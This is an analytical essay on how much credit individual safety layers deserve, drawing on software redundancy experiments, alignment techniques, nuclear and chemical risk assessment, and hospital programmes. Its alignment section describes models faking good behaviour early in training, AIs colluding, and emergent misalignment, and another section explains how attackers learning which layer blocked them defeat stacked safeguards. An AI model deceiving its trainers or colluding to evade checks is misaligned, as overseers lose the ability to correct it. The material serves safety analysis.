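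Tests can't easily confirm that a combination of layers is extremely reliable. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, 99 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and once in 10,000 requires about 46,000. By the same calculation, checking that ten layers let through only one threat in ten billion would require about 46 billion tests without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at such high reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

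### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment on independence tested N-version programming, a method for protecting critical software against programmers' mistakes. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. The method's predicted benefits depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they did and published the full results in 1986.

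Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests differed between programs because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs for each case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

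Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such cases if failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one Irvine program also failed in all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

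About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. These shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

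They suggested several explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and in a questionnaire the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest. Or compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If this also happens with AI safeguards, testing each one separately will improve it but leave the weaknesses it shares with the others.

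Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the experiment had used a casual development process, inadequate testing and too small a problem. They also claimed that their own work at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. About five years after the first results appeared, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. The latest UCLA study had counted identical faults, but different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that its researchers had tested whether the programs failed independently. They added that the study's 64-page specification had prescribed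 algorithms and data structures, leaving the programmers less room to write different programs.

Knight and Leveson were not neutral, but they had the stronger case on independence because they had measured joint failures and found no comparable measurement from their critics. They also report that a NASA-led team, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, collected the same kind of data from 20 programs and reached the same conclusion. A stricter development process might still reduce shared failures, but Knight and Leveson said nobody had run the controlled experiments needed to find out. They had warned from the start that their result came from one programming problem and might not extend to others.

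Redundancy still helped a great deal. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for systems in which three programs vote, so voting made failure about 18 times less likely. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, an improvement of several hundred times. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to add the extra programs but would have greatly overestimated how safe they made the system.

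Even identical copies can help if they run in different circumstances. *Modelling software design diversity* cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software loosely synchronised. The pair survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many faults appeared only when a machine was in a particular state. Whether multiple versions help is a practical question again now that language models can write them cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with this. Versions from a single model may share more mistakes than the 27 students' versions did.

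### Alignment techniques that fail together

Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on the main techniques for aligning AI, but Dung and Mai have compared the techniques' weaknesses in a theoretical analysis. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They then used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether each failure mode would undermine each technique.

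Three of the techniques train a model using judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgements. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI makes them, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

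The table shows which conditions would undermine each technique, according to the table in the published paper.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
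| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Early deception means that a model learns to fake good behaviour early in training, before the technique can correct it. Emergent misalignment means that training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. Dangerous generalisation means that good behaviour learned in training breaks down in new situations.

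RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest techniques to stack because they are cheap and fit easily into the way developers already train models. But stacking them is probably the least useful because they have nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Deception could defeat representation engineering, but debate is meant to expose it, and representation engineering should withstand most of the conditions that threaten debate. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general system, or that the two can be combined.

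The paper is inconsistent in places. Its table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Counting those would raise its failure modes from two to four, and it would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest, as they claim it is. They call extreme ability a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it as unclear in the table. They also write at one point that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalisation, but the table and their detailed discussion both say it is. If the table is right, debate and representation engineering still have that failure mode in common.

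A yes or no in each cell also doesn't show how likely a condition is, or how often a technique would fail under it. Two techniques that share five weaknesses could be safer together than two that share one, if the five are unlikely to matter and the one is almost certain to. The cost column also differs from the others, because a cheap technique does not help an expensive one that developers refuse to use. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they leave out monitoring and other safeguards that limit the harm from a badly aligned model. Their table is best used as a list of combinations to test, since it doesn't include the correlations needed to calculate a layer's contribution.

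### Attackers look for the common gap

An attacker who searches for holes, whether a person or an AI system, makes the layers fail together more often than they would by chance. How much the search helps depends on what the attacker can learn. The original three layers, without the shared condition, let through one attack in 100. If each attempt is a fresh guess, an attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked needs 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which layer blocked each attempt, and can reuse a trick once it works, needs about 10 attempts to beat A, another 5 for B and another 2 for C. That is about 17 in total, because the attempts needed for each layer are added instead of multiplied. A developer can therefore make the layers more useful by giving the same uninformative refusal whichever layer blocks an attempt.

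Some people argue that one strong layer is better than many weak ones against a capable attacker. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a state-backed hacker who knows of unpublished security flaws. Consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs will not keep this attacker out, however many there are, because each extra one takes little additional effort to beat. Suppose one attacker in five can get past every weak layer. Ten weak layers, or a hundred, will still let through at least 20 per cent of attackers. A single layer that stops 95 per cent of attackers at every level of skill will let through 5 per cent.

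The main reply is that, besides blocking attacks, weak layers can delay them, make them take more resources and alert the defenders, as OscarD also points out. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. If a monitor closes the account after five failed attempts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, provided that the attacker cannot easily open another account. A test that counted only blocked requests would not measure this benefit, so a layer can also contribute more than its own test suggests.

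Relying on a single strong layer is also risky, since it may have a flaw that nobody has found. Several strong layers would be better, but money and skilled people are limited, so a developer may have to choose between one strong layer and several cheap ones. The right choice depends on the attacker. Several cheap layers may be the better investment against careless or unskilled misuse. For a claim that a superintelligent AI is safe, OscarD would prefer one strong, easily checked argument over many weaker ones, but accepts that arguments of that kind are hard to find and may contain mistakes.

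Adaptive attackers also limit what we can learn from a comparison like Dung and Mai's. Two techniques might rarely fail together in ordinary use, but an attacker could deliberately create the conditions that defeat both. Dung and Mai allow for this in one case, saying that someone could cause emergent misalignment on purpose. Against such an attacker, how hard it is to trigger a shared weakness matters more than how likely it is to appear by accident.

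### Protection can encourage more risk

People who trust a safeguard may take risks that they would otherwise avoid. This risk compensation can cancel part of the safeguard's benefit or outweigh it. Knight and Leveson report that some supporters of N-version programming similarly wanted to accept less reliable individual programs because a vote among them would make up for it, and that someone had even suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the programs failing independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment did not find.

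For an AI developer, the riskier behaviour might be releasing a more capable model or giving an AI agent wider access. A filter that stops 90 per cent of harmful requests cuts successful misuse by 90 per cent if nothing else changes, but the benefit disappears if the developer responds by allowing ten times as much risky use. An ordinary test cannot detect this, because it compares the same model on the same requests with and without the filter.

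How much a filter changes the risk depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a model would create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if released without a filter, and a 1 per cent chance with one. If the developer would have released it anyway, the filter cuts the risk by nine percentage points. If the developer released the model only because it had the filter, the filter raises the risk by one percentage point instead of cutting it by nine. That extra risk might still be worth taking for the model's benefits, and it would be smaller if a competitor would have released something similar.

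Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument that safety measures could make a catastrophe worse by postponing it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

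- A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly kills 10,000 people or more.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject and consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Those who favour mitigation reject the second, because emergency measures could limit the damage. Holists object to looking only at the first failure.

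Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction does not, and that even a brief period in which safety lags behind danger could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect eventual failure, but they do not make it certain. For instance, humanity might stop building more powerful systems, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues leave for further work.

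The holist objection is stronger. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, because the town becomes the first target, but saving it is obviously right. They reply that AI is less predictable, because an early disaster might prevent a later one, and concede that the overall effect is complicated.

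A small calculation shows which assumptions the argument depends on. Suppose AI development has two stages, and a failure does 1 unit of harm in the early stage and 100 in the late stage. Without safeguards, the chance of failure is 50 per cent at each stage. The table gives the expected harm with different safeguards, both if an early failure would end development and if it would not.

| Chance of failure | An early failure ends development | Development continues |
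|---|---|---|
| 50% early, 50% late (no safeguard) | 25.5 | 50.5 |
| 10% early, 50% late | 45.1 | 50.1 |
| 10% early, 10% late | 9.1 | 10.1 |

The added safeguard makes things worse only if it stops working as AI becomes more powerful and an early disaster would have prevented a later one. Both are possible. Dung and Mai note that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) breaks down when a model's work is too advanced for people to judge, so it plausibly meets the first condition. It is much less clear that an early disaster would end AI development or make it safe enough to prevent a later disaster.

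The argument therefore gives little reason to abandon safety work, but it gives a reason to prefer safeguards that will still work on more capable systems. Cappelen and colleagues allow that some measures could be a great idea even for the doomed climber. Handles fixed to the rock would help her climb higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Their more practical warning is that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and dangerous systems may arrive sooner. They don't estimate the size of this effect, which would depend on how much investors and developers respond to safety rather than to profit and competition.

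## How do nuclear and chemical plants credit individual layers?

Nuclear and chemical engineers have spent decades estimating how much each layer protects against accidents that almost never happen. They break an accident into steps that are common enough to have data. Reactor meltdowns are too rare to show how much a diesel generator helps prevent them, but plants test their generators every month, so engineers know how often the generators fail.

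The nuclear industry calls the method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the 1975 study WASH-1400 as the turning point in PRA's development. Chemical companies mostly use a simpler, related method called layer of protection analysis.

### From a power cut to a damaged core

A PRA starts with an initiating event, which disrupts normal operation and requires the safety systems to respond. For example, a reactor might lose outside power once every 20 years on average. It must then cool its core with its own equipment. Either of two diesel generators can run an electric pump, and if both generators fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can take over. Both pumps send water through the same valve.

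A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Each generator might not start (probability 0.01), might stop too early (0.02) or might be out for maintenance (0.02). Any one of these makes the generator fail, so the engineer adds the probabilities to get about 0.05. Emergency power fails only if both generators fail, so the engineer multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.0025 if they fail independently. The steam pump fails with probability 0.04 and the valve with probability 0.00002.

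An event tree works forwards from the initiating event, with a branch wherever a system may work or fail.

| Valve | Generators | Steam pump | Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | At least one works | Idle | Core safe | 0.0499 |
| Opens | Both fail | Works | Core safe | 0.00012 |
| Opens | Both fail | Fails | Core damage | 0.000005 |
| Stays shut | Either | Either | Core damage | 0.000001 |

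The last two rows add up to 6 core-damage accidents per million years. A Level 1 PRA repeats this calculation for other initiating events, such as pipe breaks, fires and earthquakes, and adds up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency. According to a University of Idaho textbook, Level 2 also covers releases of radioactivity from the plant, and Level 3 covers their consequences.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. With a beta factor of 0.1, the core damage frequency in the example rises from 6 to about 15 per million years.

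### Four ways to rank a component

Once the model exists, an engineer can change one component and recalculate. Let R be the core damage frequency as the plant stands, R₁ the frequency if the component is certain to fail, and R₀ the frequency if it never fails. Four importance measures are in common use:

- Birnbaum importance = R₁ − R₀
- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R
- Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R
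- Risk reduction worth = R / R₀

Strictly, Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from accidents in which the component fails. The formula above gives nearly the same number when failure probabilities are small.

| Measure | One generator | Steam pump | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁, per million years | 101 | 126 | 50,000 |
| R₀, per million years | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Birnbaum importance, per million years | 100 | 125 | 49,995 |
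| Fussell-Vesely importance | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Risk achievement worth | 17 | 21 | 8,300 |
| Risk reduction worth | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |

The valve scores low on Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth because it hardly ever fails, and a perfect valve would cut the risk by only a sixth. Its risk achievement worth is very high because nothing else can cool the core if the valve stays shut. An engineer with money for improvements should therefore consider the generators and the steam pump first, but should keep inspecting the valve.

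A component's removal value is R₁ − R, or 120 per million years for the steam pump. Like removal values, these measures cannot be used to divide up credit. The Fussell-Vesely figures for the two generators, the pump and the valve add up to 267 per cent, because they contain the same double counting that inflates stand-alone values.

Regulators and plant owners use the rankings to decide which equipment needs the strictest testing, how long a component may stay out of service, and which requirements they can relax. Relaxing requirements is the hardest of these in practice. Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers observe in *On the Role of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informed Regulation*, a paper attached to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), that PRA has exposed both gaps in safety and systems that add little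 to it. They say regulators have typically responded less aggressively to the superfluous systems than to the gaps.

### How a layer earns credit in a chemical plant

A full PRA is too expensive for every tank and pipe in a chemical works. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), reports that companies used to argue about how many protections were enough, and the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) replaced these arguments with a short calculation. The analyst takes one initiating event and one bad outcome, multiplies the event's frequency by the failure probability of each layer in between, and compares the result with a limit the company set in advance.

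Much of the work lies in deciding which layers may enter the calculation at all. A layer traditionally has to meet four conditions:

- Independent: it works whatever started the accident and whichever other layers have failed.
- Specific: it can detect and stop this particular accident.
- Dependable: its failure probability is known and low enough to rely on.
- Auditable: someone can check, through tests and records, that it still works.

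CCPS now lists seven core attributes for a protection layer. They include access security and management of change, because a layer that anyone can switch off or alter may not work when an accident happens.

Suppose a petrol tank would overflow 0.1 times a year without protection. An alarm prompts an operator to stop the flow, and together they fail one time in ten. A separate automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. With both layers, the tank overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Removing the shut-off would raise the frequency to 0.01 a year, while removing the alarm would raise it to 0.001. If the company's limit is once in 100,000 years, the company needs to add a third layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

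If the alarm and the shut-off read the same level gauge, and that gauge causes half of the shut-off's failures, both layers fail together about 0.0055 of the time instead of 0.001. The tank then overflows 0.00055 times a year, more than five times as often as in the simple calculation. Jin explains in *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* that under LOPA a dependent layer should get no credit, though many plants have layers that are only partly dependent. Giving the alarm no credit produces an estimate of 0.001 overflows a year. This overestimates the risk, which is much safer than underestimating it by counting both layers in full.

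The rule helps only if analysts follow it. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites sent LOPA studies to British regulators. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven of them in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain, and several handled the links between initiating events and protective layers inconsistently. Some analysts had split an initiating event into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which may have made overflows look unrealistically rare. Human error dominated many of the estimates. Only one study tested how sensitive its result was to its assumptions, and it varied a single number.

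One company had used a limit of one in a million without explaining what the risk was or who faced it. Chambers and colleagues worked only from the documents, so they could not tell whether the tanks were unsafe. They found that the consultants who wrote most of the studies had generally recommended high-integrity overflow protection anyway, and they thought this was sensible because the calculations were so weak.

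### How close did a near miss come?

PRA and LOPA estimate in advance what a layer should contribute. The NRC also studies real events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a committee that reviewed WASH-1400 in 1978 and urged the regulator to analyse precursors, events that could have been the first steps of a serious accident. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down the next year, and the subsequent inquiry called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry.

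If an initiating event has happened, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage. They treat the failures that occurred as given and assume that everything else fails at its usual rate, including equipment that worked during the event. For example, if the imaginary reactor lost outside power and both its generators failed, the probability would be about 0.04, because only the steam pump was left to prevent core damage. For the same power cut with no other failures, it would be 0.00012.

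If equipment was broken but no initiating event occurred, analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was out of action. One generator's removal value is 95 per million years, so a generator that was broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, would add 19 in a million to that probability. Analysts also check whether other equipment was out of action at the same time. For example, a generator may fail its monthly test and turn out to have been broken for weeks while the other generator was down for maintenance.

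An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, has two of the highest scores on the NRC's list. In 1985 it lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, an operator's mistake cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve stuck open. That event scored one in a hundred. In 2002 inspectors found that the lid of its reactor vessel had degraded, and that a clogged drain and faulty pumps might have hampered emergency cooling. Together these problems scored six in a thousand, and no later event on the list is a significant precursor.

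These scores show why counting near misses is a poor way to measure risk. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 near misses, or precursors, between 2015 and 2024, and two of them carried about 65 per cent of the total risk. A regulator could halve the number of precursors and barely reduce the total risk if those two remained.

Hunter also reports no statistically significant rise in any group of precursors, and takes this as a sign that plant owners' risk management and the NRC's oversight are effective. The data support only the weaker conclusion that risk from the events in the programme did not visibly increase. Crediting the oversight would require an estimate of what would have happened without it. Failed diesel generators may also be a problem that is not visible in the average. They featured in 16 precursors in three years, which ties the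 programme's record.

The accuracy of a score is also limited by the plant model used to calculate it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the programme put little emphasis on detailed models of individual plants in its early years, so its oldest scores are rougher than recent ones. The NRC's plant models did not all include earthquakes until 2017, or high winds until 2020. Most still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately. The programme excludes reports about security.

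### Should a layer have to justify itself?

By the 1990s, PRA had become good enough to suggest that some nuclear safeguards were not worth having, which raised the question of whether a regulator should drop a layer that PRA shows contributes little. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained in 1999 that arbitrary appeals to defence in depth were blocking sensible changes. It thought these appeals had delayed new rules on digital control systems, for instance, and made plants too cautious about easing quality checks on less important parts.

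Sorensen and colleagues called the two sides of this dispute structuralists and rationalists. Structuralists ask "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" about every barrier, and require another one behind it. They also want a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting their effects. They would therefore require a reactor to have a containment building and an emergency plan even if an accident seems very unlikely. Rationalists set a numerical limit on risk, calculate whether the plant meets it, and then examine the uncertainty in the calculation. They add layers to make up for what the calculation may have missed.

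The two views can differ widely on the containment building. The committee says that if core damage happens no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, a containment that fails half the time is generally enough to meet the NRC's goal for early deaths. A strict rationalist could conceivably approve a reactor with no containment. The committee also wanted a limit on how uncertain the calculated risk may be. A plant that met the other targets but exceeded this limit would need a stronger containment or a lower calculated risk.

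A rough calculation shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a PRA puts core damage at one in a million per year, and the containment would hold in nine accidents out of ten. The containment then prevents 0.9 major releases per million years. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that the analysts have missed something and the true frequency is one in a thousand per year. The expected frequency of core damage rises to 11 per million years, and the containment prevents almost 10 releases per million years. More than nine tenths of its contribution comes from the possibility that the PRA is wrong.

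A rationalist can accept all of this and include the 1 per cent in the calculation, but no reactor data can show whether the right number is 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent. Structuralists don't have to choose a number, but they also have no way to tell when a plant has enough layers. Sorensen and colleagues concede that neither view reliably settles that question, and that under both, knowledgeable people end up discussing the risks and agreeing on what to require.

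Structuralists had also overlooked some accidents because they considered barriers one at a time. PRA revealed a sequence in which high-pressure reactor water bursts through a connected low-pressure system. The water can then escape outside the containment, so even a strong containment does little good.

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which regulators would keep the structuralist approach for the main lines of defence, so that no plant could rely on prevention alone, and use the rationalist approach for the details. Where the PRA left something out, as fire models then left out smoke, regulators would require a barrier. Sorensen and colleagues expected the rationalist approach to provide the stronger foundation once the models had improved. The NRC's *Defense in depth*, a glossary entry last updated in 2021, still states that a plant should not depend exclusively on any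 single layer, however robust.

### The test at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled nearly all the generators, much of the switchgear and many of the batteries. Three reactor cores melted over the following days.

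*Fukushima, Defense-In-Depth, and Risk-Based-Regulation* (2011), a blog post written seven weeks after the accident, asked whether it had proved defence in depth superior to regulation by calculated risk. The post stated that neither an earthquake of that size nor a 15-metre tsunami had been considered credible beforehand. That is a serious problem for a PRA, which gives no weight to events its analysts leave out. A generator's calculated importance also changes considerably once the model includes a flood that disables all the generators.

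But miscalculation was only part of the failure. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach it, and the company did not act on the estimate in time. A rationalist can fairly answer that the owners should have taken an uncertain estimate seriously. Any case for using the rationalist approach in practice still has to account for the chance that owners will not take such estimates seriously.

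The accident does not vindicate the structuralists either. Fukushima had several layers of the kind they ask for, and one flood disabled most of them. More generators in the same basements would have added almost no protection. An air-cooled generator on higher ground survived because its design and position were different, and it kept reactors 5 and 6 cool. The structuralist question was the right one, but someone had to ask it about the sea defences and accept that those defences might fail completely.

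The accident gives more support to the structuralists on emergency planning. Moving people away after the cores had melted still reduced their exposure to radiation, though the hurried evacuation killed some hospital patients and elderly residents. A plan that looks worthless because the calculated risk is low can matter a great deal if the calculation is wrong, provided the plan is good.

Regulators kept both approaches. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, acknowledged in *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* that the accident had raised questions about the effectiveness of defence in depth, and advised on how to implement it better. American plants bought portable pumps and generators under a strategy called FLEX, for use when the installed equipment fails. Engineers adopted this layer because their models might be wrong. The NRC later used a model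 to estimate the layer's value, adding FLEX to a PRA of a plant with two reactors, and found that it lowered the risk.

### What AI developers would need

Reactor engineers have failure data that AI developers lack. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes how Idaho National Laboratory collects and checks operating records for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The laboratory's *System Study* of emergency power covers 1998 to 2024. The NRC also publishes tables of component failure probabilities with their uncertainties, and factors for common-cause failures. AI developers can test a filter on millions of requests, but they have few records of how it performs against people seriously trying to cause a catastrophe.

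Some of the nuclear numbers also rely on expert judgement. For instance, the estimated frequency of a large pipe break comes partly from a structured survey of experts (Idaho National Laboratory, 2007). But the nuclear model also contains many measured values, while an AI developer would have to rely on judgement for most of the important ones.

Old data are useful in a nuclear plant because the equipment changes slowly. A generator that failed one test in a hundred over the past decade will probably fail about as often next year. But a monitor's record against one AI model may be a poor guide to its performance against the next, as with OpenAI's Sol and Astra.

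Independence is also easier to check in a physical plant. An engineer can trace two pumps back to their power supplies and walk through the rooms to see whether one fire or flood could reach both. People can still miss obvious connections, as they did at Fukushima. Two AI safeguards may share a weakness because they were trained on similar data. A diagram of the system would not show that weakness, so developers have to look for it by attacking both safeguards together.

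Both industries built these methods mainly for accidents. *A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* identifies assumptions in LOPA's mathematics that fail when someone attacks the plant deliberately. Initiating events no longer occur at a steady rate, and the attacker may disable a protective layer before triggering one.

AI developers can adopt the conditions that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) sets for crediting a safeguard more easily than its failure probabilities. A developer can check whether a monitor would still work if the model behind it had been stolen or had learned to deceive, who can switch the monitor off, and when it was last tested. If the developer can't answer these questions, the cautious choice is to keep the monitor running but give it no credit in the safety calculation.

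## What have medicine, road safety and epidemic control learned about crediting one measure among many?

Enough people are harmed in hospitals, on roads and in epidemics for researchers to estimate a safeguard's effect from outcomes, whereas reactor engineers build up their estimates from component failures. But plentiful data do not settle which measure deserves the credit, because outcomes might have improved anyway and the effects of measures introduced together are hard to separate.

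### Infections that fell everywhere

A central line is a tube that ends at or near a patient's heart, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, covering patient and staff with full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin as an insertion site, and removing unneeded lines. Staff used a checklist and could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

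Infections fell from an average of 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 about a year and a half later. (One patient with a line for one day is one catheter-day.) The median unit reached zero within three months, but a typical unit could record zero in a quarter by chance. It had about 500 catheter-days per quarter, so at 1.4 infections per 1,000 it would expect 0.7 infections, and about half of such quarters would have none.

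The study compared each unit's infections with its own earlier record. Pronovost and colleagues could not assign starting dates at random, because every team wanted to choose its own. They had no infection data from units outside the programme and did not monitor whether staff followed the five practices. They still argued that the programme was the likely cause, because units had started at different times of year, infections kept falling, and nobody had seen similar drops outside Michigan.

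England then tried to copy the result. More than 200 units joined a programme called Matching Michigan between 2009 and 2011, in four groups that started at different times. With this staggered introduction, the units still waiting show what would have happened without the programme:

Effect of the programme = change in units that have joined − change in units still waiting

If infections fall from 4 to 2 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group and from 4 to 2.5 in the groups still waiting for the programme, the programme's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.5 per 1,000. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would have produced an estimate of 2.

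Infections in England fell to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, matching Michigan. But *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections fell just as fast in units that were still waiting to join the programme. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2012), who ran the English study, concluded in *Matching Michigan* that the decline was probably part of a wider improvement across the health system. The size of the fall is also a little uncertain, because units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

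Better-controlled studies suggest that the Michigan result was at least partly real. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a trial elsewhere that assigned hospitals at random and found that those using the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend. Another analysis compared 95 Michigan hospitals with 364 in the surrounding region and found a larger fall in hospital deaths in Michigan, but not in deaths within 30 days.

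The two results are compatible if the programme's contribution depended on what each place was already doing. When the Michigan programme began, only 19 per cent of its hospitals put chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. England's health department had been promoting much the same practices since 2007, along with compulsory reporting of some infections. The English study therefore estimated something close to a removal value, which is how much more common infections would have been without the programme but with the earlier policies still in place. That value can be near zero even if the practices themselves prevent most infections.

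Joining a programme also doesn't guarantee that staff will change what they do. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 participating English units and found that one had transformed its practices, five had increased existing efforts and 11 had changed little. Some staff saw the programme as one more order from the government. The English organisers had also dropped much of the regular contact between units that may have helped in Michigan. These visits explain the result better than the infection counts can, although 17 units are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

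### What was in the bundle?

Even a perfect comparison of units with and without the Michigan programme would show only the bundle's combined effect. Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate the five practices separately. The units also introduced a daily goals sheet and a programme to improve safety culture, and each hospital got regular feedback on its infections. If the bundle cut infections by two thirds, chlorhexidine might have accounted for nearly all of the reduction, or the practices might have worked only because colleagues were now watching. In the notation used earlier, the study estimated v for the full set of measures, but calculating a Shapley value or a removal value also requires v for smaller sets.

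Surgical checklists are a second example. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, studied eight hospitals around the world before and after they adopted a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found much smaller changes across more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications hardly changed.

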